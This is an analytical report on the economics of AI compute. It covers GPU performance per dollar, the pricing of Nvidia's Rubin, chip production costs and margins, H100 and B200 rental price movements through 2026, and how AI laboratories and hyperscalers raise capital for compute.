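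*Trends in GPU price-performance* also measured speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone now uses for large models. One of the researchers later wrote in a comment on the paper that this was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats. The researcher added that true progress was probably faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, from October 2025, still uses 32-bit speeds and warns that real performance may be higher.

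*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a narrower estimate, covering only the leading data-centre chips. To compare these chips, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the cost per chip includes a share of the rest of the server and the links between chips. It adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas the 2026 series uses consumer prices.

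The estimated rate of improvement can depend more on which chips are compared than on the method used. According to Epoch AI's overview, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, a gain of about 60 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022. The overview also reports that computation per dollar has generally doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 per cent a year, and that Blackwell continues this trend. A sustained rate of about 40 per cent a year would fit most of this evidence, and 49 per cent may prove too high once 4-bit formats have spread.

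### What a fixed budget would have bought

If a laboratory had kept its training budget at the 2020 level, adjusted only for inflation, and always bought compute at the latest performance per dollar, its purchasing power would have grown only as fast as the hardware improved. With performance per dollar rising 30 per cent a year, it could buy 4.8 times as much compute after six years (1.3⁶), or 10.9 times as much at 49 per cent a year (1.49⁶). Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute rose about 10,000-fold over roughly the same period.

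With GPT-3's budget, such a laboratory could now train a model with about 1.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. A 10,000-fold increase through better hardware alone would take 23 years at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one.

The calculation probably overstates hardware's contribution. It applies a rate measured since 2023 to the whole period, and it assumes that chips would have improved just as fast if nobody had spent more on them. Chip makers pay for new designs out of sales, so with flat budgets they would have earned far less from AI and probably released new accelerators more slowly. But weaker demand could also have lowered prices, which would have raised performance per dollar. Neither effect is likely to close a gap of three orders of magnitude.

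### What peak speed per dollar leaves out

The series uses peak speeds, so it leaves out utilization, the share of peak speed that training runs achieve. In Epoch AI's 2023 report, utilization ranges from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide it among chips. If a new chip has twice the peak speed but utilization falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the real gain is 1.6-fold.

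Utilization can fall partly because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. In the same report, the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every 4 years, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Nvidia has since improved memory faster. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, reads 19.2 according to Nvidia, almost six times as much within about four years. But 8-bit arithmetic became nearly nine times as fast. An H100 can do about 600 such operations for every byte it reads and a Rubin GPU about 900, so programmers have to reuse each number more often to keep the chip busy.

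Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduces an index of capacity for running models as agents that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. The index applies to serving customers, which depends more on memory than training does.

Google's and Amazon's chips look unusually cheap in the series because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the cost of Amazon's Trainium2 at about $4,000. The chip is about two thirds as fast as the H100, so on these figures it delivers more than four times the H100's speed per dollar. An outside customer would pay more. This hardly affects the growth rate,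 since the same fit for only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives about 48 per cent a year.

The series also covers only chip prices, leaving out servers, network equipment, buildings and electricity. If these do not become cheaper as quickly, total compute per dollar improves more slowly than chip performance per dollar. The series counts chips when they are sold, which can be months before they start running.

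### Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is the newest test of the trend. The standard product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. As of late 2026, Nvidia says that production is increasing and that racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other cloud companies.

Nvidia does not publish a price. Morgan Stanley estimates that large customers pay $55,000 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The table below combines this estimate with Epoch AI's data for earlier chips. Prices for the A100, GB200 and GB300 are implied by Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures, and the last two columns are scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

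| GPU | 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | Price | Performance per dollar in 16-bit | Performance per dollar in the best format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | $13,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 0.99 | $26,000 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | $37,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | $42,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | $55,000 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Rubin has a large advantage in short number formats but barely improves on the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 scored 0.8 on this scale in 2023, when it still cost $30,000. From then until Rubin's arrival in the third quarter of 2026, performance per dollar grew about 28 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and about 60 per cent a year in the best format. The rate that applies to a laboratory depends on the precision it trains in, which laboratories rarely disclose. Rubin reaches its full score in both 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a developer who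 can train in 8 bits gets the whole benefit.

Rubin's gain could be smaller still. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that Morgan Stanley's figures show the cost of GPUs rising 57 per cent from Blackwell to Rubin, while the table implies a rise of only about 30 per cent from the GB300. If the cost rose 57 per cent, Rubin would deliver about 1.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar in the best format, rather than 1.8 times, and almost exactly the same in 16-bit.

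The comparison is less favourable and less certain for whole racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that the newer rack costs $7.8 million and a GB300 rack about $4 million. The newer rack's 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each, account for just under $4 million, or about half its price. On those figures, the rack price nearly doubles, so performance per dollar rises only about 20 per cent in the best format and falls by almost a fifth in 16-bit. But Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) cites reports of $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300 rack, which would raise the gain in the best format to 80 or 90 per cent.

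Other estimates for Rubin are higher than Morgan Stanley's. The trade publication DigiTimes expects a rack to cost up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The investment bank Bernstein expects $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expects high-bandwidth memory to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027 and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on. At that price, the 288 gigabytes on each Rubin GPU would cost about $15,000.

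Gains look larger in tests on real models than in the specifications. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin engineering samples delivered five times the GB200's performance per dollar when running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. NVIDIA projects that training a model of 10 trillion parameters in a month will take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin as with the GB200. At the prices in the table, that would be about 2.7 times as much training per dollar spent on GPUs. Rubin's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only 3.5 times the GB200's, so the projection also assumes that Rubin will achieve a larger share of its peak. No independent training result has yet confirmed the projection.

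## How the GPU market has set prices since GPT-3

Better designs and cheaper manufacturing give a laboratory more compute per dollar only if chip prices fall as well. Nvidia sells its accelerators for several times what they cost to make, and their owners rent them out at hourly prices that can move quite differently from the sale price. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell by 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by about 40 per cent in six months, although the chip had not changed.

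### Production cost, sale price and rent

The production cost of a chip is what Nvidia pays its suppliers to make it. The sale price is what a buyer pays for the chip, and the rental price is what a customer pays per hour to use a chip that someone else owns.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the chip's production cost with reported sale prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The last row below is the total minus the other four rows.

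| Component of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The dies that do the arithmetic are among the cheaper parts of a B200. Memory costs three times as much, because each B200 carries 192 gigabytes at about $15 per gigabyte. Failed packages are expensive because Nvidia cannot recover the dies and memory inside them. If 80 per cent of packages work, Nvidia needs parts for 1.25 packages to make each working one, which adds a quarter to the $3,800 cost of dies and memory.

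Most of these inputs are not public. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and added them up. It had no price for packaging, so it estimated how much TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, earns from packaging Blackwell chips and divided that by the number shipped. The total leaves out research, software and the rest of the server. An error of $2,000 would make little difference. At a sale price of $35,000, Nvidia keeps 82 per cent if a chip costs $6,400 to produce and 76 per cent if it costs $8,400.

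That share is the gross margin. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put it above 85 per cent for the H100. Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower, probably because it sells many of its chips in servers and racks with other, lower-margin parts. It was 62 per cent in the financial year to January 2021 and 57 per cent two years later, after demand for gaming cards had collapsed. It jumped to 73 per cent in the year to January 2024, as H100 sales took off, and has stayed near that level. NVIDIA (2025) reported 73.4 per cent for the quarter to October 2025. A year later, the company reported a margin of 74.8 per cent on revenue of $115.8 billion, compared with 75.0 per cent the quarter before.

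At a margin of 75 per cent, the price of a chip is four times its production cost. If Nvidia cut its margin to 50 per cent, its prices would halve and each dollar would buy twice as much compute. Hardware progress of 49 per cent a year takes 1.7 years to produce the same gain. But Nvidia could make this cut only once, and it would not increase the supply of chips if the factories were already full.

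According to Epoch AI's figures, Google got about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e in late 2025 as buyers got from Nvidia's GB300. Google pays no Nvidia margin on its own chips, but differences in design may explain part of the gap.

Higher costs can also take time to reach the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices, although its components and manufacturing have become more expensive. Nvidia therefore expects its gross margin to fall from 75 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027. It plans to raise prices in the following financial year, when it expects a margin of 72 to 73 per cent, but has not said by how much or for which products.

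A doubling in the price of the B200's memory would by itself raise the cost of making the chip to about $10,000, counting the memory lost in failed packages, and cut the margin at a sale price of $35,000 from 82 to 71 per cent.

Rent is less closely tied to cost. An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 comes to about $52,000 with its share of the server and network, using the mark-ups in Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates. Over six years of continuous use, that is $1.00 an hour before electricity, buildings, interest and idle time. An investor who expects to earn less than this in rent will not buy the chip. Once the chip is running, however, the purchase money is already spent, so the owner will accept any rent above the running costs if nobody offers more. In a shortage, the owner can charge far more than a dollar an hour.

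### An illustrative model of spending and supply

A simple model illustrates how much compute bigger budgets or lower production costs add at different supply elasticities. The elasticities below are invented.

Let S be the total that all buyers spend, c the cost of producing one unit of compute, p the price of a unit and Q the number of units sold. The buyers spend their whole budget, so

Q = S ÷ p

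Sellers supply more when the price rises relative to their cost. With a supply elasticity of ε, and with units chosen so that no other constants are needed,

Q = (p ÷ c)^ε

Replacing p in the second equation with S ÷ Q and solving for Q gives

compute sold = (S ÷ c)^(ε/(1+ε))

| Supply elasticity | Compute if spending rises fourfold | Price if spending rises fourfold | Compute if production cost halves | Price if production cost halves |
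|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1× | 4× | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 1.41× | 0.71× |
| 3 | 2.83× | 1.41× | 1.68× | 0.59× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 1× | 2× | 0.5× |

With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is ½, so quadrupling spending doubles both the amount of compute bought and the price per unit. Halving the production cost lowers the price by only 29 per cent, so sellers keep part of the saving as a higher margin.

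With fixed supply, the exponent is 0 and sellers deliver the same amount of compute regardless of S and c. Extra spending only raises the price, while cheaper production only raises sellers' margins. If supply could expand without limit at a constant cost, competition would hold the price at the production cost, and buyers would get the full benefit of extra spending and cheaper production.

When chip supply is fixed, a laboratory can still get more compute by outbidding the others. Suppose ten laboratories spend $1 billion each on a fixed supply of 100,000 chips. Each gets 10,000 chips at $100,000 apiece. If one laboratory doubles its budget, total spending rises to $11 billion and the price to $110,000. That laboratory now gets about 18,200 chips, and the other nine get about 9,100 each. If those nine then double their budgets to recover the chips they lost, all ten laboratories get 10,000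 chips again, but at $200,000 apiece.

So far, total spending S has not depended on the price of compute. If demand is elastic, meaning that purchases grow by a larger percentage than the price falls, S rises as compute gets cheaper. For example, if buyers take 2 per cent more compute for every 1 per cent fall in price and the supply elasticity is 1, halving the production cost lowers the price by 21 per cent, increases the compute sold by 59 per cent and raises total spending by 26 per cent.

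Spending on AI services seems to fit this pattern. SemiAnalysis describes a steep fall in the cost of producing a token while Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to perhaps $44 billion. But Anthropic's models also improved, and customers might have spent more on them regardless of price. Over a few months, demand may even be inelastic. If AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) supposes, GPU rents could rise a long way before customers cut back.

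Supply elasticity depends heavily on how much time suppliers have to expand. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 rose from $1.8 billion in early 2023 to $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024, while the estimated price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $28,000. The extra money therefore bought more chips instead of raising prices. In the model, that looks like almost unlimited elasticity, but suppliers had a year and a half to expand. Extra spending cannot buy more chips within a month if nobody has started making them.

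Nvidia also charges less than the model assumes, which is the price at which demand would equal supply. According to Tom's Hardware, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Customers who get chips can rent them out at whatever price the shortage allows, so part of the profit from scarcity goes to cloud companies. The shortage also means that a laboratory's place in Nvidia's queue can matter as much as its budget.

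### Crypto mining and the H100 shortage

Language models contributed little to the GPU shortage that began in 2020. During the pandemic, people bought computers for work and games while chip factories were already full. Cryptocurrency miners also bought graphics cards, because they could earn coins by running the same calculation over and over. Their demand rose and fell with coin prices, then largely disappeared in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined on GPUs, switched to a system that needs no mining.

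Laboratories train on data-centre GPUs, not gaming cards, so this shortage probably affected them less than it affected gamers. Li's estimate for GPT-3 used a rent of $1.50 an hour for a V100 in 2020, but no good rental series exists for later years. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s* (2024), some older cloud companies had lost money when GPU rents collapsed after the crypto years, so in the next boom they wanted protection against another fall.

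That boom came in 2023, when companies rushed to train their own models after the success of ChatGPT. The H100 was the best chip for the job, and Nvidia could not make enough of them. Nvidia reported revenue of $18.1 billion for the quarter to October 2023, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Cloud companies used the shortage to demand contracts of three to five years at $4 or more per GPU-hour, typically with 50 to 100 per cent paid up front. Latent Space reports that many model developers, especially in image generation, signed to be first in line for a new cluster, so that they could finish a model in time to raise their next round of funding.

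In the first half of 2023, the middle half of surveyed one-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour, according to the pricing history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. A quarter of customers paid more. Longer commitments normally earn a discount, so a start-up that paid $4 an hour for three years was paying extra for early delivery. For 1,000 GPUs, that contract came to $105 million. At $2 an hour, the price in the title of a Latent Space article a year later, it would have cost half as much.

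### The decline of 2024 and 2025

H100 rental prices fell throughout 2024 and most of 2025. The figures below are from SemiAnalysis, in dollars per GPU-hour. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment. The composite index combines market prices from many providers with contract surveys and gives the most weight to hyperscalers.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
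|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | | 6.62 |
| Q2 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | |

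The composite price was more than twice the contract price in 2023 but only about a fifth higher by March 2026. The composite index fell by 58 per cent and then levelled off, and it does not show the rise in contract prices in early 2026.

H100 contract prices only partly support Latent Space's 2024 description of the decline as the bursting of a bubble. The middle of the price range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 per cent a year. If new chips deliver 30 to 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, an old chip should lose 23 to 33 per cent of its value a year because customers have a better alternative. Over the whole period, the H100's price therefore fell slightly more slowly than hardware progress alone would suggest. Only the fall in 2024, which was 29 per cent between the first quarter and the last, looks like a burst bubble.

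Competition between cloud companies also pushed rents down. Before late 2025 they had plenty of unrented GPUs, and SemiAnalysis describes several companies bidding for each contract because an idle chip earns nothing. The companies also expected H100 rents to drop further once Blackwell chips arrived in volume.

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sale price for the H100 fell by 13 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while one-year rents fell by more than 40 per cent, so the companies that had bought the chips bore most of the loss. Purchase prices may have stayed high into August 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026) collects price guides that list a single H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 that month, although such guides are weaker evidence than recorded sales.

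Sellers' statements about such a market can be misleading. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in the company's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". That month, one-year H100 contracts cost $1.45 to $2.00, close to their lowest level since the series began. Huang may have been right about the newest chips, or about capacity reserved by large customers, but customers could still rent an H100 for little more than half the 2023 price.

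### The rise of 2026

Contract rents began to climb in January 2026. By March the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts had reached $2.35 an hour, up 38 per cent from October, and on-demand H100s had sold out. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and that some had offered Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on the spot market, where prices vary with demand. Half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells rental data and helps customers find GPUs, but its survey covers more than 100 buyers and sellers.

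Both demand and supply pushed prices up. Customers needed far more chips to run AI agents and generate images and video. Memory also became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory. This led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. Others ordered hardware early to avoid further price increases, which tightened supply again.

Cloud companies can lengthen contracts as well as raise rents. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*. For a customer who needs chips for only one year but has to pay for three, the total bill rises by much more than 20 per cent.

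In SemiAnalysis's data, a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.40 per GPU-hour in April 2026, a fifth less than in the first half of 2023, though some customers renewed at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Latent Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* reports a claim by Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, that an H100 had become worth more than when it was new. He could have meant how much work today's models can do on the chip rather than its rent.

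Prices for shorter rentals moved differently. The company Ornn publishes an index that tracks spot prices using only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an analysis of Ornn's data in the autumn of 2026, and two news reports about the analysis give different figures for the price increase since January.

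| GPU | Asianet Newsable | iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | "risen" | 9% |

The second column comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Asianet Newsable separately reports that rents were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would have been if each GPU had lost value in a straight line over six years. Those are also iXBT's lowest and highest figures, so iXBT may have mistaken this gap for the increase since January, which could explain the discrepancy.

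This explanation works only if the depreciation line starts before 2026. A line that started at the January price would have fallen by autumn, so every chip's gap above it would be larger than its increase since January. The gap is larger for the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the H200 and the B200. Until a16z's definitions are clear, the safe reading is that rents for the H200 and B200 more than doubled and rents for the H100 rose by between a third and a half.

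Other reports of Ornn's data are consistent with this. iXBT reports that B200 rents first fell to about 23 per cent below their January level. Tunguz gives $2.31 for early March and $4.95 about six weeks later. If $2.31 was the low point, the January price was about $3.00, and a rise of 111 to 120 per cent from January would bring the B200 to $6.30 to $6.60 in the autumn. The H200 rented for between $3.47 and $3.78 in mid-June, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026).

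The two firms' prices are harder to reconcile in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices rose by about a third between January and March, whereas Ornn's H100 price fell by about 23 per cent at one point and did not start rising until May. Perhaps customers who feared a shortage hurried to sign contracts before the companies that rent by the hour noticed any change. Or the two firms may track different providers.

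### Why two H100 prices can both be right

In mid-October 2026, one index listed the H100 rental price as $2.74 an hour and another listed it as $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes how both indexes work but doesn't name them. The lower price comes from completed rentals at neoclouds and gives more weight to larger ones. The higher price is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers, where a small provider's listing counts as much as a large one's.

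Advertised prices can be higher or lower than what customers pay. Large customers negotiate discounts, and a provider with no free GPUs may leave its old price on the website. On-demand prices often stay the same for months because providers usually change them only when nearly all their GPUs are in use or too many are idle. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of GPUs in use a better guide than price to demand for on-demand GPUs.

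GPU price indexes differ in how they treat and weight providers. A draft method for CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) uses advertised on-demand prices, excludes hyperscalers and limits each provider to a quarter of the total weight. Up to that limit, it weights every listing equally, regardless of how many GPUs the listing represents. SemiAnalysis' composite gives hyperscalers extra weight. A guide to Silicon Data's *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* separates neoclouds from hyperscalers and puts neocloud H100s at about $2.60.

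The choices have financial consequences because Intercontinental Exchange, which runs commodity and stock exchanges, announced plans in May 2026 for futures contracts that pay out according to Ornn's index. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for oil and gas, now also assesses GPU rents daily. It covers four Nvidia models and separates on-demand rentals from cheaper ones that the provider may interrupt. The completed rentals at $2.74 are better evidence of a laboratory's costs than the listings at $3.53, but both are prices for customers much smaller than a frontier laboratory.

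### Old chips and large contracts

Rising rents for the H100 are strong evidence of scarcity because newer chips have a lower production cost per operation. Normally customers move to the newer chips, and owners of older ones have to cut rents to keep their customers. Rents for old chips can rise only if customers can't get enough of the new ones, or if the new ones have become expensive too.

A B200 is roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the version. At the January 2026 price of about $3.00 for a B200, customers paid $1.20 to $1.30 for the equivalent of one H100, less than the $1.50 to $2.05 that an H100 cost on a one-year contract. At the later price of $6.30 to $6.60, they paid $2.50 to $2.90 for the same computing speed, close to the $2.74 that an H100 cost in October. These comparisons are rough, and the B200's larger memory makes it worth more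 for serving customers than its arithmetic speed suggests. But they indicate that most of the saving from the newer design had shifted from renters to the chips' owners.

The scarcity did not extend to every old chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the advertised prices of three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and that of chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and A100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For still older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest group's increase partly reflects a change in its makeup, since the B200 was hardly available in October 2024 and cheaper chips made up the group then. The oldest group's fall suggests that, even in a shortage, some chips are too slow or have too little memory for most current work.

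Frontier laboratories do not pay these prices for most of their compute. The largest ones own chips or sign contracts for four or five years. SemiAnalysis describes typical deals of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 GPUs. The laboratory and the cloud company negotiate the price privately, and it can depend on how much the laboratory prepays, what network and storage it wants, and whether a hyperscaler guarantees the payments. A laboratory that signed in 2024 keeps paying the 2024 price even if spot rents change.

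Short-term rents can also exaggerate a change in the whole market. In a hypothetical market, 100,000 GPUs all rent for $2 an hour, 90,000 of them on long contracts and 10,000 on short ones. A laboratory then takes 2,000 of the short-term GPUs on a long contract, still at $2, leaving 8,000 for the other short-term customers. If each 1 per cent increase in rent reduces their demand by half a per cent, the short-term rent must rise by 56 per cent, to about $3.12, to bring demand down to 8,000. The average rent across all 100,000 GPUs rises by less than 5 per cent, and the total amount of compute stays the same.

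In 2026, laboratories with long contracts also rented GPUs for shorter periods and renewed the leases on their old H100 and H200 clusters, which left fewer GPUs for other renters. Higher rents affect even a laboratory whose own price is fixed. It could instead sublet its chips, as some renters did in early 2026, so training means giving up that income. When its contract ends, it has to negotiate at the new prices.

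## How laboratories raise and commit the capital

A long contract fixes what a laboratory pays for chips, but the supplier has to believe the laboratory can still pay years later. This was hardly an issue in 2020, when a training run cost a few million dollars. Since then laboratories have taken money from cloud companies, venture investors and customers, and most recently from lenders and the stock market.

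### Cloud partners and investors

Cloud companies were natural early investors because much of their money came back as payment for computing. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge*. Leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Part of the revenue that returns this way is profit, which lowers the net cost of the investment, and the investor also keeps its stake in the laboratory.

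Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Inter Capital reports that Amazon had already invested $8 billion when it promised in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more. Only $5 billion of the new money came up front, and the rest depends on milestones. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

Venture rounds grew just as quickly. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion that September and $30 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, almost nineteen times the size of its March 2025 round. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

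Anthropic then sold shares to the public for the first time, closing its initial public offering (IPO) on 20 November 2026. The company received $91.6 billion of the proceeds before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, all of which make or rent out computing hardware.

### Revenue and the compute bill

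Customers now supply much of the money too. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before its IPO, so its finances are better known than those of any other independent frontier laboratory. The table gives its revenue and its spending on compute and infrastructure in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
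| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about 1.7 |

The first-quarter compute figure is the half-year total of $8.95 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*) minus the second-quarter figure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies' quarterly figures are normally unaudited.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, whereas Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives about $5 billion. Epoch AI's figure is much more plausible, because the lower one would mean that Anthropic spent less than in the second quarter, just as large new contracts began.

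Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Its revenue per dollar of compute then fell in the third quarter, because compute spending grew by more than 70 per cent while revenue grew by 47 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company had warned its margins might shrink when new hardware arrived before the revenue it would support.

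The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. Its leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. For 2026 there are only run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a run rate of more than $40 billion for August, three times the figure a year earlier. In October an unnamed source told Reuters that the run rate had reached $50 billion and that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which is more than its run rate for most of the year. OpenAI therefore still needs investors to pay for part of its compute.

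The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The combined figure is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, revenue grew faster than compute spending, which Epoch AI estimates is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

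### Hyperscalers run short of their own cash

Until recently, hyperscalers could use operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, to pay for the data centres they rent to laboratories. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their combined operating cash flow grew about 23 per cent a year. If these trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

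The five companies spent $230 billion on capex in that quarter and generated $199 billion in cash flow, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A year earlier, they had $61 billion left over after capex. Capex more than doubled over that year, growing well above the earlier trend. Epoch AI's extrapolation had Alphabet's capex exceeding its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's doing so later that year, but by the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft was still covering its capex from cash flow.

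One quarter of data isn't enough to establish how large the gap is. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last three months of the year, so the gap could narrow or even close for a while. CryptoPotato's article is also second-hand and doesn't specify whether Binance counted finance leases as capex. Epoch AI excludes them, and including them would make the gap look larger. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast a smaller shortfall of $12 billion for the quarter, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*.

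The five companies remain profitable. A company pays for a data centre when it builds it, but deducts the cost from profit over the years it is used. The companies now have to fund further growth in capex from savings or outside capital. Companies issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October 2026, 90 per cent more than in all of 2025. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of ordinary and convertible shares in June, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports. By October Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

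Analysts' average forecast for the five companies' 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

### Why companies commit before demand is known

More compute lets a laboratory train better models and serve more customers, and one that runs short can lose customers within weeks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that she had expected the company's capacity to catch up with demand but that it had not.

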